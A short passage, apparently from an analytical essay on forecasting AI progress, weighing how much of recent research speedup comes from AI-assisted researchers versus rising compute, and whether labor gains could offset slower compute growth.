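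AI may still have been the original cause, since the extra hardware would have been less useful without faster researchers. But to forecast the effects of a slowdown, we need to know how much progress would remain without the extra hardware, and Tadepalli's accounting is more relevant to that question. Anthropic's spending on compute was also rising rapidly, so METR could not observe researchers with better AI and a fixed supply of chips.

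If Cotra's tenfold speedup is real and came mostly within the past year, it exceeds the 5.5-fold yearly growth in labor needed to offset a halving of compute growth. But keeping the horizon on trend would require a similar gain every year, while slower compute growth would also be holding back the AI systems that provide the labor.
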